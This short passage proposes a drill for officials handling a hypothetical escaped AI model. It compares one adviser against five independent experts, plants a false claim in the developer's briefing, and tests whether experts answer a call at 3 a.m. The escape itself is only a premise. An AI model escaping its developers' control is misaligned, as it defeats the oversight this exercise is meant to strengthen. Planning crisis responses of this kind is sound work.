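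An exercise could test the consultation process. Two groups of officials would get the same escaped-model case, one with a single adviser and the other with five experts who answer separately. The organisers would put a false statement in the developer's briefing and give one expert a fact that contradicts it. They would measure how long each group took to find the error and whether finding it changed the group's decision. Running the exercise at 3 a.m. without warning would also show how many experts answer the phone at that hour.
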